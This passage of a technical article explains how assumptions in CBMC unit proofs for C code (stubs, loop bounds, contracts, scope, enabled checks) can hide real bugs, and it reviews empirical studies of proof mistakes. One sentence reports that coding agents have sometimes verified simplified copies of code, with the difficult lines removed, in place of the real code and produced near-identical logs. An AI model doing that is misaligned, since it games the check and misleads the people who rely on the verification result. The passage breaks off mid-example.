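An assumption such as `dst != NULL` in the harness is narrower. It means only that callers never pass a null pointer for that input, and doesn't cover failed allocations inside the component itself. Many embedded systems have their own allocators, such as `pvPortMalloc` in FreeRTOS, and a stub for one of these must return null in some executions if the proof is to cover a full heap.

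### Device registers

Low-level code often controls hardware by reading and writing fixed memory addresses, a technique called memory-mapped input/output. Nothing in the C source allocates these addresses, so CBMC treats an access to them as out of bounds unless the harness declares them with `__CPROVER_allocated_memory(address, size)`. CBMC exempts the declared range from its out-of-bounds checks, so if an engineer makes the range too large, CBMC can miss a stray write to the extra addresses.

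Even with the right range, the model is incomplete, because a device can change its registers at any time. Suppose the real `read_count` gets its number from a register:

```c
size_t read_count(void) {
    if (*COUNT_REG > 16)         /* first read */
        return 0;
    return *COUNT_REG;           /* second read */
}
```

If CBMC treats the register as ordinary memory, both reads give the same value, and CBMC can prove that the result is at most 16. On the real device, a longer message may arrive between the reads, and the function returns 17.

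The simplest remedy is to let every read return an arbitrary value, which covers anything the device might do but can cause many false alarms. If the code marks the register as `volatile`, C's keyword for memory that can change on its own, *goto-instrument*'s `--nondet-volatile` option makes such reads arbitrary, according to ManKier's manual page. An engineer who knows more about the device can write a function called `__CPROVER_mm_io_r`, which CBMC then uses for reads. The CPROVER Manual's example returns 2 at address 0x1000 and an arbitrary value everywhere else. Like any other stub, this function can be too restrictive and leave out values that the real device could return.

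*Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (Cook, Khazem and colleagues, 2020) proves that the first code to run on Amazon's servers is memory safe. The proof had to account for both the register addresses and the behaviour of the devices. Cook and colleagues point out that leaving out the addresses causes false alarms, while leaving out the devices' behaviour hides bugs. They also wanted the result to hold however badly someone had corrupted the configuration data, partly because suppliers' firmware sometimes leaves configuration registers unlocked by accident. A loose model suits that goal because it covers strange configurations as well as expected ones.

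One of their changes made the analysis faster but reduced its coverage. The boot code had its own `memcpy`, which copies memory in a loop, and long loops are slow to analyse. The team had CBMC replace this code with a built-in model that copies a block in one operation, so the rest of the proof relies on the real `memcpy` behaving like the model.

### Function contracts

None of the proofs so far has had to show that the real `read_count` respects the stub's limit. A *function contract* makes such a proof possible. It states what a function requires from its callers (the precondition), what it guarantees when it returns (the postcondition) and which memory it may change. For the original two functions, the contracts could be:

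```c
size_t read_count(void)
__CPROVER_ensures(__CPROVER_return_value <= 16)
__CPROVER_assigns();

void load(uint8_t *dst)
__CPROVER_requires(__CPROVER_is_fresh(dst, 16))
__CPROVER_assigns(__CPROVER_object_upto(dst, 16));
```

The `requires` line specifies a pointer to a separate, valid block of 16 bytes. CBMC checks the function's real code against its contract, and uses the contract in place of the function when checking a caller. CBMC's *Requires and Ensures Clauses* calls these two uses enforcement and replacement.

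| | Enforcement (the function's own proof) | Replacement (a caller's proof) |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | assumed | asserted |
| Postcondition | asserted | assumed |

Every assumption in one column is an assertion in the other. This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each proof may rely on an assumption as long as another proof establishes it. If the real `read_count` can return 17, the proof of `load` still passes because it uses the contract, but the proof of `read_count` now fails, whereas no proof failed with the handwritten stub.

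During replacement, CBMC gives arbitrary values to the locations listed in the `assigns` clause and leaves everything else unchanged. ESBMC's *Function Contracts and Modular Verification* explains that this lets the caller's proof keep using facts already established about the rest of the program. If `read_count` also reset a global variable missing from the list, the caller's proof would still use the old value. Enforcement catches this because it rejects writes to anything outside the list. According to CBMC's *Function Contracts*, enforcement also gives all static variables arbitrary values first, so the proof isn't limited to the function's first call.

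The separate results combine only if someone runs both halves, and for the precondition this means a check at every call. Suppose the program calls `load` from two places:

```c
void on_message(void) { uint8_t buf[16]; load(buf); }
void on_status(void)  { uint8_t tag[8];  load(tag); }
```

The proof of `load` assumes a 16-byte buffer. The proof of `on_message` replaces `load` with its contract and checks that `buf` has 16 bytes. The proof of `on_status` was written to check other parts of that function, so it replaces `load` with an empty stub, `void load(uint8_t *dst) { }`. All three logs end in "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", but in the real program `load` can write eight bytes past the end of `tag` when `on_status` calls it. If the proof of `on_status` had used the contract, CBMC would have reported a failed precondition at the call.

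The same gap exists when a caller has no proof at all. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using `read_u32`, a helper from VibeOS, an AI-generated operating system. The helper reads four bytes from a pointer without checking that four bytes are there. The paper adds a packet parser in which the helper's callers do the checking. The parser rejects packets shorter than 8 bytes, reads an item count from the header, and continues only if `8 + 4 * count` is at most the packet's length. Item `i` occupies the four bytes starting at `8 + 4 * i`, so even the last item ends within the packet.

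These checks establish the precondition of `read_u32` for every call inside the parser, if the length passed to the parser is correct. But both functions are public, so code elsewhere could call `read_u32` with a two-byte buffer or pass the parser a length larger than the real buffer. A proof of the parser's internal calls would not cover either case.

Sun and colleagues report that language models often write code with safety conditions that hold at the existing calls but that the function itself never enforces. This makes the contract harder to recover, because a reader has to infer it from the callers. It also makes adding a caller risky, because the new caller may leave out the check. Their tool has a language model propose the missing contracts and accepts a stricter precondition only after checking it against the known callers.

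### When assumptions contradict each other

The tightest environment model of all permits no executions. Three lines are enough:

```c
__CPROVER_assume(n <= 16);
__CPROVER_assume(n > 16);
assert(0);
```

No value of `n` satisfies both assumptions, so E has no solutions. E ∧ ¬P therefore has none either, whatever P is, and CBMC reports success. This success is vacuous, as in the earlier example where a low loop bound kept every execution from reaching the assertion.

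In practice, the first of these lines might be in the stub for `read_count` and the second in a caller's harness meant to test long messages. A single assumption can also be impossible to satisfy, such as one that an 8-bit number is greater than 300. The contradiction may also affect only one branch. If the harness assumes `n > 16` only in a "long message" mode, CBMC still checks short messages properly, so the run produces many real results alongside the empty ones for long messages. CBMC's coverage mode can find an assumption that leaves nothing to check, but the user has to turn it on.

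Contracts offer some protection here too. If a precondition is contradictory, the function's own proof passes vacuously, but the precondition fails at every call that execution can reach. A contradictory postcondition makes checks after the call pass vacuously in every caller's proof, but the function's own proof fails if any execution returns. An ordinary harness with a handwritten stub has no second proof to expose the contradiction.

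## Which code and which kinds of error fall outside the check?

The stub for `read_count` exists because someone left the real function out of the scope. The scope determines which code CBMC examines, and the enabled properties determine which errors it can report in that code. Either can cause CBMC to miss a real bug even when every assumption in the harness is true.

### Why engineers cut programs into components

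The solver cannot handle whole programs because, as Amusuo and colleagues explain, it works on an NP-complete problem, and no known method is fast on every large formula. Across their 73 unit proofs, formula size explained about 85% of the variation in running time, while program size explained about 3%. Three proofs ran out of memory on a machine with 188 GB until the team removed a single library function, `memmove`, which copies a block of memory.

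The team started each proof with one source file and added another only to resolve a false alarm. The median proof covered 185 lines of C and ran in 25 seconds. FreeRTOS's engineers had included every file that a component could reach. Their proofs stayed closer to the real program but had more variables to model and took longer to run.

A wider scope doesn't always find more bugs. In the AutoSOUP experiments, Amusuo and colleagues tried two scopes on the same 60 known vulnerabilities. Proofs limited to one file exposed 40 of them, and proofs that included neighbouring files exposed 39. The wider scope exposed three vulnerabilities that the narrow one had excluded, but the average component grew from 126 to 419 lines, and more proofs ran out of time or memory or stopped their loops too early.

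Choosing the scope can also mean choosing between versions of a function. FreeRTOS defines its allocator, `pvPortMalloc`, in 13 source files, and the engineer has to select one when running the setup script in CBMC's training guide. The guide uses `heap_5.c`. A proof of that version is no evidence about a product that ships with `heap_4.c`.

### Errors that cross a boundary

A memory error usually has two steps. The program first computes a bad pointer or length, and later uses it. If the steps are in different components, the proofs of both can pass. Suppose an engineer fixes `load` so that it never writes more than 16 bytes, and a second file sends the data on:

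```c
size_t loaded;                   /* shared with send.c */

void load(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = read_count();
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n && i < 16; i++)
        dst[i] = 0;
    loaded = n;                  /* may exceed 16 */
}

/* send.c */
void send_all(const uint8_t *src) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < loaded; i++)
        put_byte(src[i]);
}
```

If `read_count` returns 20, `load` writes 16 bytes but records 20 in `loaded`. The proof of `load` passes even if the stub for `read_count` can return 20, because every write stays inside the buffer. The proof of `send_all` also passes if its harness assumes that `loaded` is at most 16, which looks reasonable because the buffer holds 16 bytes. The real program then sends the four bytes after the buffer as well.

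A harness that calls `load` and then `send_all` on the same buffer would find the bad read at `src[16]`. Asserting `loaded <= 16` at the end of the harness for `load` would also catch the error, but the harness's author would have to know that another file relies on that limit. When the solver can handle it, the safest approach is to check the code that computes a length together with the code that uses it.

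The solver often lacks the memory to check additional files. Amusuo and colleagues put 89 known defects back into the four operating systems they studied. CBMC missed three at first because the bad access was in a function in another file, but found them once that file was added. Six more defects also needed an extra file, but CBMC ran out of memory when it was included.

Function pointers can leave code unchecked without any visible stub. CBMC replaces a call through a pointer with a list of possible targets from the files in the build. In the training guide's example, which has no checks enabled, the list ends with `ASSUME false`, so CBMC discards every execution in which the pointer has some other value. If the build leaves out the file containing the real target, CBMC never analyses that function. The guide warns about the opposite mistake, including an extra file that adds an impossible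 target and slows the solver down.

### Which errors CBMC looks for

Within the scope of the check, CBMC reports only violations of the properties it is set to look for. Debian's *CBMC(1)* lists the checks that have been on by default since version 6.0 and those that a user must request.

| Check | On by default | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| `--bounds-check` | yes | an index outside an array |
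| `--pointer-check` | yes | an access through a null, freed or out-of-range pointer |
| `--pointer-primitive-check` | yes | an invalid pointer passed to one of CBMC's own pointer functions |
| `--signed-overflow-check` | yes | a signed result that does not fit its type |
| `--div-by-zero-check`, `--float-div-by-zero-check` | yes | division by zero |
| `--undefined-shift-check` | yes | a shift by too many bits |
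| `--unwinding-assertions` | yes | a loop that can exceed its bound |
| `--unsigned-overflow-check` | no | an unsigned result that wraps around |
| `--conversion-check` | no | a value that a type conversion changes |
| `--pointer-overflow-check` | no | pointer arithmetic that overflows |
| `--memory-leak-check`, `--memory-cleanup-check` | no | memory that the program never frees |
| `--float-overflow-check`, `--nan-check` | no | an infinite or undefined floating-point result |
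| `--enum-range-check` | no | a value outside its enumeration |

Some optional checks would matter for `load`. If a programmer stores the count in a `uint8_t`, a 260-byte message sets `n` to 4, because eight bits can hold only 0 to 255. `load` then writes four bytes and loses the rest of the message. Every default check passes, but `--conversion-check` reports the lost value.

The check for unsigned overflow is off by default because C defines the result, which wraps around, and plenty of correct code relies on this. But wrapping can also be a bug. The training guide describes an allocator that kept doubling a size until it was large enough for a request. On a 64-bit machine the size eventually wrapped to 0, doubling it then changed nothing, and the loop ran forever. The unwinding assertion failed at bounds of 4, 40 and 80, which revealed the problem.

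CBMC has few ways to detect that a program never finishes. Kroening and colleagues explain that its built-in properties all concern whether some execution can reach a bad state. A server that waits forever without answering may not reach one.

Projects can also drop a check they once used. FreeRTOS's *Remove or rework assumptions in queue proofs* records a change that removed `--pointer-overflow-check` from the proofs of its queue code to accommodate newer versions of CBMC. In the training guide's example, a program that computes `array + SIZE_MAX`, far outside the array, passes the ordinary pointer check as long as it never uses the result, but fails the overflow check.

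Other options affect the assertions that programmers write. `--no-assertions` makes CBMC ignore them, `--property` restricts the run to one named property, and `--assert-to-assume` turns each assertion into an assumption, so CBMC discards the executions that would have failed. Amusuo and colleagues point out that vacuous results also add to the number of properties that CBMC counts as verified.

### What the function is supposed to do

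Memory safety places no requirement on the function's result. A `load` that writes the right bytes in the wrong order passes every built-in check, just like one that writes nothing. To rule out such mistakes, someone has to write down what `load` should do. For the simplified version that fills the buffer with zeros, the harness could be:

```c
size_t count;                    /* what the stub returned */

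size_t read_count(void) {
    count = nondet_size_t();
    __CPROVER_assume(count <= 16);
    return count;
}

void harness(void) {
    uint8_t dst[16];
    size_t k = nondet_size_t();
    __CPROVER_assume(k < 16);
    uint8_t old = dst[k];
    load(dst);
    assert(dst[k] == (k < count ? 0 : old));
}
```

The assertion requires the first `count` bytes to be zero and the others to keep their old values. Because `k` can be any position, one assertion covers the whole buffer. It fails if `load` writes nothing or always clears all 16 bytes.

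Functional properties are easy to leave incomplete. The training guide's proof for its quartile function assumes that the input is between 0 and 24 and shows that the result is 1. The proof would still pass if the function returned 4 for every input from 25 to 49, because no assertion covers those inputs. The expected result can also be wrong. If the message format counts a two-byte header that `load` should skip, the assertion above repeats the programmer's mistake and the proof passes.

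### A buffer inside a larger structure

CBMC's idea of memory safety has a gap of its own. So far `dst` has been a separate array. In real programs, it is often a field:

```c
struct message {
    uint8_t data[16];
    uint8_t verified;            /* 1 after a signature check */
};

void harness(void) {
    struct message m;
    load(m.data);
}
```

The structure occupies 17 bytes. Suppose the stub can return up to 17 and the loop bound is 18. On the seventeenth pass, `load` writes to `dst[16]`, the byte that holds `verified`. If the value written comes from an incoming message, the sender can set `verified` to 1 and make an unsigned message look genuine. CBMC still reports success, because its pointer check only tests whether the write stays inside the allocated object, here all of `m`. If the stub can return 18 and the bound rises to 19, the next write falls outside the structure and CBMC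 reports a failure.

Amusuo and colleagues missed two of the 60 real vulnerabilities in this way with the narrower scope and four with the wider one. AutoSOUP had chosen loop bounds that let the loop run past the end of the field, but not always past the end of the structure.

The array-bounds check misses this error because `load` receives a plain pointer, which carries no record of the field's length. It would catch the error if the loop wrote to `m.data[i]` directly. For `load`, the original harness with its separate 16-byte array is a better test because the seventeenth byte then lies outside the object. The function contract from the previous section also works because it allows `load` to change only 16 bytes. A third option is to save `m.verified` before the call and assert afterwards that it hasn't changed.

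### Library functions, timers, interrupts and threads

According to Kroening and colleagues, CBMC's models of common C library functions often allow more behaviour than the C standard does, which is safer than allowing less. But some functions have no model. Two of the 89 defects in the 2025 study came from unsafe calls to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into a buffer without checking the buffer's size. CBMC 6.3.1 didn't support `sprintf`, so it missed both. In the AutoSOUP experiments, a memory leak went unreported because the project freed memory with its own function, which CBMC didn't support.

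The checks in both studies also missed a bug that depended on a timer. A harness that calls a function once does not simulate the passage of time, so a handler that should run thirty seconds later never runs unless someone adds a call to it.

Interrupts are harder because they can occur between any two steps. Suppose `load` checks that a global `count` is at most 16 and then uses `count` as its loop limit. An interrupt handler that sets `count` to 20 after the check causes an overflow. An ordinary harness runs `load` without interruption, so CBMC misses the overflow. Treating `count` like a device register would expose the bug.

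CBMC has some support for threads. Kroening and colleagues give an example in which two threads each read a bank balance, add an amount and write the result back. CBMC finds an order of steps in which one update overwrites the other, and verifies the program once locks protect the balance. Its support for pointers in threaded code is weaker, and a run can end with the message "pointer handling for concurrency is unsound". Amusuo and colleagues excluded components with memory shared between threads from their study. ESBMC also covers multi-threaded C programs and may suit such code better.

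The result of checking threaded code depends on the memory model. According to Debian, CBMC defaults to sequential consistency (`sc`), in which all threads' reads and writes take effect in a single order that preserves each thread's own order. Many modern processors reorder memory operations, so a program can pass the check under this model and still fail on the hardware. The `--mm` option selects a different model.

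CBMC's standard checks also don't test whether nested calls and large local arrays fit on the stack of a small device. ManKier's page for goto-instrument lists a separate option, `--stack-depth`, that adds a limit on the size of the call stack, and another option for data races.

### Build settings and integer widths

C leaves the size of several types to the machine and the compiler. Unless the user specifies an architecture, CBMC analyses the program for the computer on which it runs, often a 64-bit laptop or server. The product may be a 32-bit device. This variant of `load` reads four-byte words into a buffer with room for four of them:

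```c
void load_words(uint32_t *dst) {
    uint32_t n = read_words();
    if (n * sizeof(uint32_t) > 16)
        return;
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = 0;
}
```

On a 64-bit machine, the multiplication produces a 64-bit result, so the size check is correct and the proof passes with a bound of 5. On a 32-bit machine, `n = 1,073,741,824` gives a product of 2 to the power 32, which wraps to 0. The size check still passes, and the loop writes far past the buffer. With `--arch arm`, CBMC models a 32-bit machine and the proof fails. Other options set the byte order and whether a plain `char` can be negative.

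Compile-time settings also limit what a proof covers, because they determine which lines are compiled. If a project puts a length check between `#ifdef STRICT` and `#endif`, a proof that defines `STRICT` doesn't cover a release built without it. For Zephyr, one of the four operating systems in the 2025 study, Amusuo and colleagues had to build a complete kernel to generate the header files and extract the right compiler options.

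CBMC's compiler, goto-cc, reduces this risk by replacing the ordinary compiler in the project's build. It accepts the same options and produces a model for CBMC. In one mode it also runs the ordinary compiler and stores the model inside the resulting program file, so the program and the model come from the same command line. CBMC analyses the C source, so the proof still passes if the ordinary compiler translates a correct line into faulty machine code.

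### What remains trusted

The translation from C to a formula can also contain errors. In 2018, qaphla, in *Soundness bug with unconstrained pointers*, reported that CBMC verified this program:

```c
int *x;
x[0] = 1;
x[1] = 2;
assert(x[0] == 2);
```

The second line sets `x[0]` to 1, and nothing afterwards should change it to 2. CBMC treated all writes through the uninitialised pointer as writes to one object, regardless of the index. Kroening replied that the problem disappears with `--pointer-check`, which is now on by default. Ordinary C code rarely uses uninitialised pointers, but qaphla pointed out that CBMC's own code for function contracts created them.

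CBMC has improved a great deal since its early versions. In one benchmark category, about a sixth of the results from version 4.6 were wrong, while Kroening and colleagues counted one wrong answer in recent releases. Developers still find errors of this kind. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / diffblue/cbmc issues and pull requests* lists an open fix labelled "soundness" from around the release of version 6.7.0.

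A few options weaken the analysis deliberately. Debian describes `--dfcc-simple-invalid-pointer-model` as "faster, unsound", and `--symex-complexity-limit` makes CBMC abandon a path that grows too complicated.

The solver is easier to cross-check than CBMC's translation of the C code. When the solver finds a counterexample, an engineer can often check it by running the program on the same inputs. When it returns "unsatisfiable", there is no execution to run, but CBMC can pass the problem to another solver, such as Z3 or Bitwuzla. Agreement between two solvers makes a solver bug unlikely, but it does little to rule out a mistake in the translation, because both solvers depend on it.

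The build script selects the source files, the architecture, the checks and the version of CBMC, and a small change to it can alter what the result means. For instance, adding `--verbosity 1` hides warnings. Pinning the version at least keeps the defaults from changing unexpectedly, and NewReleases' *github diffblue/cbmc cbmc-6.10.0* gives a ready-made container image for version 6.10.0. The script must also point to the code that the product uses, because coding agents have sometimes verified simplified copies instead. CBMC prints file and function names beside its results, but a copy of `load.c` with the difficult lines removed can produce an almost identical log.

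## How often do people get these choices wrong?

People wrote almost all existing unit proofs, so their record is the baseline for judging proofs that agents write. In one study, researchers put 89 known defects back into C code, and carefully written proofs caught 66 of them at the first attempt. In another, researchers examined 2,005 proofs from open-source projects and found 35 with mistakes in what they check. Neither study measured the rate of silent violations, which would require comparing a large set of harness assumptions with the programs around them.

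### Putting known bugs back

Amusuo and colleagues took their 89 defects from a public database of vulnerabilities in four embedded operating systems: Zephyr, RIOT, Contiki-NG and FreeRTOS. One member of the team restored each defect by undoing its fix, which usually meant removing a validity check. Other members wrote the 73 unit proofs, knowing which functions to verify but not what was wrong with them.

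The proof writers followed a fixed procedure. They started every loop with a bound of 1 and raised it only when CBMC's coverage report showed unreached lines. When CBMC reported a memory error, they looked for the smallest assumption about the inputs or the missing functions that would eliminate it. They then searched the rest of the program for a way to violate that assumption and, if they found one, treated the error as a real bug. A proof was finished when it ran to the end, covered every reachable line and left no memory error unexplained.

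| Result | Defects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the first attempt | 66 | |
| Found after a change to the proof | 4 | needed a higher loop bound |
| | 3 | needed another source file |
| | 1 | needed longer strings |
| Missed | 10 | CBMC ran out of memory |
| | 2 | unsafe calls to `sprintf`, which CBMC doesn't support |
| | 1 | the error happens in a timer event |
| | 1 | the function had changed too much |
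| | 1 | unknown |

The five defects that needed a higher loop bound or longer strings all involved fixed-size buffers, like the one in `load`. The procedure stopped raising a bound once the proof reached every line, which in `load` happens long before the bad write. A low bound is less likely to miss an overflow when the harness lets the buffer have any length, because the solver can then choose a one-byte buffer and overflow it on the second pass. The stopping rules also didn't include unwinding assertions, which would have shown that these loops could run further.

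In the study, 92 loops needed a bound of their own, meaning the proof couldn't reach full coverage without one. A bound of 2 or 3 was enough for 58 of them, while string and memory-comparison functions needed up to 65. These are the bounds needed for coverage, and finding the bug sometimes required a higher one.

In four of the ten memory failures, CBMC ran out of memory before the defect was put back in the code, so it produced no result that anyone could mistake for a success. The other six were the defects that needed an extra file. An engineer who had stopped at one file could have finished the proof and missed a real bug in the program.

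The proofs also exposed 19 defects that nobody had planted: 12 out-of-bounds reads, five out-of-bounds writes, a null pointer access and an arithmetic underflow. Maintainers have fixed five of them, which had severity scores above 8 out of 10. None of the 19 was in FreeRTOS, probably because its engineers had already verified the same functions.

An ordinary team might do worse than 66 out of 89. The proof writers knew that every function on their list had once contained a defect, which Amusuo and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more persistent. But the functions were also larger and more complex than most in these systems, which makes the task harder. The results may not apply outside embedded systems.

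The study doesn't show how many of the assumptions in the finished proofs were true. The team searched for violations by hand and used intuition to decide which assumptions to examine first. Of the 113 function models they wrote, 105 described only the return value.

### Two FreeRTOS harnesses

FreeRTOS's own engineers had already written proofs for eight of the functions, apparently in 2020. Amusuo and colleagues compared these with their own proofs and found that the engineers' proofs covered less of the code, even though they had a wider scope and higher loop bounds.

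The proof for received TCP packets covered 10.76% of its code because an assumption in the harness fixed the packet length at an invalid value. A proof for the function that parses DNS replies covered 5.75%, and Amusuo and colleagues attribute this to a similar problem. They also found that some harnesses let the packet length vary up to a limit, while others fixed it at one size, which can hide bugs that only shorter packets trigger.

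Low coverage doesn't prove a mistake, though. Kolyakov and colleagues found 49 proofs in FreeRTOS's networking library that covered less than half of their code. In 41 of them, the report included one-line placeholders for functions that the engineers had deliberately left out. Without the placeholders, the median coverage of those 41 was 96%. The invalid packet length is stronger evidence against the TCP harness, because it would be wrong at any level of coverage.

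### What 2,005 proofs assume

Kolyakov and colleagues searched public repositories for uses of CBMC and Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, to see what choices people make in practice. Filtering left 457 suitable projects. They chose twelve for each tool, favouring popular and mature projects from a range of fields, and ran every proof they found.

| | CBMC (C) | Kani (Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 1,320 | 685 |
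| With at least one precondition | 78.7% | 32.7% |
| With a stub or contract in place of a function | 44.8% | 5.0% |
| With an explicit loop bound | 68.9% | 25.3% |

Across both tools, 63% of proofs had a precondition, 31.2% replaced a function and 54% set a loop bound. These counts are low because the researchers left out stubs in files that several harnesses share, and because a line such as `uint8_t dst[16]` restricts callers but wasn't counted as a precondition. About half of the replacements were contracts that the project also checks against the real function. The rest included 572 models written directly in harness files.

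Most harnesses are short, with a median of seven lines and one precondition. Among the proofs that set a loop bound, the median of the largest bound was two, which allows a single pass through the loop. All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, and only two proofs failed them, so most of these loops are that short under the harness's assumptions.

People mostly accept a tool's default checks. The CBMC projects had 96.9% of the default checks switched on, but only 52.8% of the optional ones. The Kani projects had all the default checks on and none of the optional ones. Only two of the twelve C projects checked for memory leaks. No project had explicitly turned off a default check, but FreeRTOS still used CBMC 5.95.1 and so lacked some of the checks that became defaults in version 6.0.

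Of the 2,005 proofs, 1,948 ran to completion, and none of these reported a property violation. This is expected of proofs that projects run routinely, since someone has to fix a failing proof before work can continue. It also means that we can't use the pass rate to distinguish good proofs from bad ones.

The median proof covered 98% of the code it could reach, but larger projects had proofs for a much smaller share of their functions. The projects ranged from 35 to 12,570 functions, and the proofs for any one project covered between 1 and 264, so most functions in a big project have no proof. The rank correlation between project size and the share of functions covered was −0.85, where −1 would mean that the share always fell as project size rose.

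The average CBMC user may get these choices wrong more often than the users in this sample. Ten of the twelve C projects are Amazon or FreeRTOS libraries, and Amazon maintains FreeRTOS, so much of the C data reflects the habits of one unusually experienced company. The sample also includes no private code.

### Errors that still pass

Kolyakov and colleagues also looked for checks that don't test what they were meant to test. They found 35 affected harnesses in ten of the 24 projects, and 34 of these still completed successfully. In 24 of the harnesses, the condition under test was wrong. In the other eleven, a faulty restriction excluded relevant executions or kept the check from doing anything.

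One error in mlkem-native, an encryption library, affected eight harnesses. A function contract was supposed to say that, in some cases, a buffer keeps its old contents. But it saved the buffer's address instead of its bytes. The same mistake in a harness for `load` would look like this:

```c
uint8_t *old = dst;              /* copies only the address */
load(dst);
assert(dst[k] == old[k]);        /* compares a byte with itself */
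```

The assertion is true whatever `load` does. The harness in the previous section avoids this by saving the byte with `uint8_t old = dst[k]`.

Five harnesses had a mistake with the order of operations. This one is from s2n-tls, Amazon's library for encrypted connections:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The line was meant to join a high byte and a low byte into one number and compare it with the stored result. But C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the line compares only `lo` with the result and then combines the answer with the high byte. Whenever `hi` isn't zero, the expression is true even if `*dest` is wrong. Another pair of parentheses would fix it.

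The third error affected eight harnesses and involves an assumption. A Rust library called x86_64 has proofs for addresses that should make the program panic, meaning stop with an error, and for addresses that shouldn't. Written in C style, the line that separates them was:

```c
p = (addr != A) || (addr != B);  /* A and B are different */
assume(p == panic_mode);
```

No address can equal both `A` and `B`, so `p` is always true. When `panic_mode` is false, the assumption can't hold, and the proof for ordinary addresses passes vacuously.

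These 35 harnesses are only 1.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did much of the reading and flagged suspicious properties, which a researcher then reviewed. The review is a good reason to trust that the listed errors are real, but it provides little information about errors the model overlooked. The researchers also found that two runs of the model agreed on 97% of decisions, but those decisions were about which category a property belongs to.

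The search was also more likely to find mistakes that are visible in the harness or contract, so it could easily have missed a plausible but false limit in a stub.

### Verified systems with wrong assumptions

False assumptions about a program's surroundings have undermined much more ambitious proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. It found 16 bugs, even though the systems' developers had written unbounded proofs.

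Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In Verdi, this code assumed that a single call to the operating system's `recv` function would return a client's entire request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate could overwrite a newer value with an older one.

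Of the remaining five bugs, two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. After more than eight months of searching, the researchers had found no bugs in the verified protocols, although mature unverified systems have many. They then built a set of tests aimed mainly at the boundary between verified and unverified code, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. *MutDafny* (2025) starts from the same study and looks for weak specifications by making small changes to verified programs.

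### What Amazon gained, and what its proofs missed

Amazon's engineers cite this work as evidence that overly strong assumptions cause bugs even in verified systems. Their paper, *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020), describes their own use of CBMC. Its main example is AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures that much of Amazon's other C code relies on. One full-time engineer and two interns verified 171 functions in 24 weeks and found 83 issues, all of which the team fixed.

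| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Null pointer access | 57 |
| Wrong behaviour | 11 |
| Integer overflow | 10 |
| Other memory-safety errors | 5 |

Amazon rated 50 of the issues as low severity, 31 as medium and two as high. Both high-severity issues were integer overflows, a kind of bug that extensive testing had missed. In one, the library multiplied a list's length by the size of an item to decide how much memory to allocate. If the product wrapped around, the library allocated too little memory for the list.

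The team also took unusual care over its assumptions. They wrote preconditions as ordinary C functions, which the library's developers reviewed, and added them to the library as assertions that run during tests. If `load` contained `assert(n <= 16)` after the call to `read_count`, a test in which the real function returned 20 would fail. In a second library, Amazon's assertions exposed inconsistent test cases this way. Some questions about preconditions took long discussions to settle, such as whether an empty list must have a null data pointer.

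Such care takes time. A new member of Amazon's team verified about 1,500 lines of operating system code in a month, while Amusuo and colleagues estimate that their procedure could cover 1,200 lines in a day. The figures cover different work, because Amazon was also trying to establish what the developers intended. Amazon's own staff wrote its account, which has no comparison group, but the company has kept using the method. In 2025, CBMC developer Michael Tautschnig told ETAPS, a European group of software conferences, that verification has the greatest impact when it runs automatically on every code change.

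Even these proofs contained mistakes. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting the proofs for AWS C Common to other tools. Their paper, *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), reports no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) similarly reports no new memory-safety bugs but some missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation.

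One of the Amazon errors was in a proof about multiplication. The function under test multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the result is too large. When the function reported an error, the harness was supposed to confirm that the multiplication had overflowed, but it checked whether adding the two numbers would overflow. Nobody noticed because the harness allowed the first number to be only 0 or the largest possible value, and for those two values the wrong test gives the right answer. The engineers had added that restriction because the full check was too slow. Priya and colleagues used a faster tool, removed the restriction and immediately got a counterexample.

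Even with the assertion corrected, the proof doesn't cover the multiplication code that ships. When CBMC analyses the library, a build setting replaces that code with CBMC's own overflow check.

Another error was in a stub for deleting an entry from a hash table. The stub left out the write that lowers the count of entries, which hid a second mistake in how the harness set up the table. A third proof used "and" where its author meant "or", so execution could never reach some of its assertions. CBMC's coverage report had already shown the unreached line.

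The most consequential error was in the condition for a valid byte buffer, which allowed a null pointer even when the buffer's recorded capacity was above zero. Under the proofs' other assumptions, memory was always allocated, so the error had no visible effect until Priya and colleagues let `malloc` fail. When they reported it, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed many related problems. The faulty condition had been in the library for at least two years, in proofs that developers had reviewed and that ran on every proposed change.

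## Which assumptions can an AI agent's code change break without a warning?

The last section covered mistakes that were in the proofs from the start. A correct proof can also go wrong later, when someone changes the program but not the proof. Suppose a project reruns the unit proof of `load` with a current version of CBMC after every change, keeping the harness, stub, loop bound and command the same. A coding agent then makes one of seven edits to the program. The results in this table follow from CBMC's documented behaviour.

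| Edit | Assumption that fails | Rerun | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop test becomes `i <= n` | none, the code itself is wrong | fails | CBMC reads `load.c` on every run |
| The real `read_count` can return 32 | the stub's limit of 16 | passes | the stub replaces the real function |
| A new caller passes 8 bytes | callers pass 16 writable bytes | passes | the harness is the only caller in the check |
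| The loop goes over the buffer twice | 17 tests of the loop condition are enough | fails | the unwinding assertion is on |
| A helper moves to another file | the listed files contain the whole component | fails | a call to a function without a body is a failed check |
| New code sits behind a build switch | the proof compiles the code that ships | passes | the preprocessor removes the new lines |
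| An interrupt handler changes the count | the count stays the same while `load` runs | passes | the harness never runs the handler |

On CBMC 5.95.1, with its older defaults, the same command would pass after all seven edits.

### Three edits that CBMC reports

With `i <= n`, a 16-byte message makes both the pointer check and the unwinding assertion fail.

The second edit that fails is less obviously a mistake. An agent asked to wipe the buffer twice might write:

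```c
for (size_t i = 0; i < 2 * n; i++)
    dst[i % n] = 0;
```

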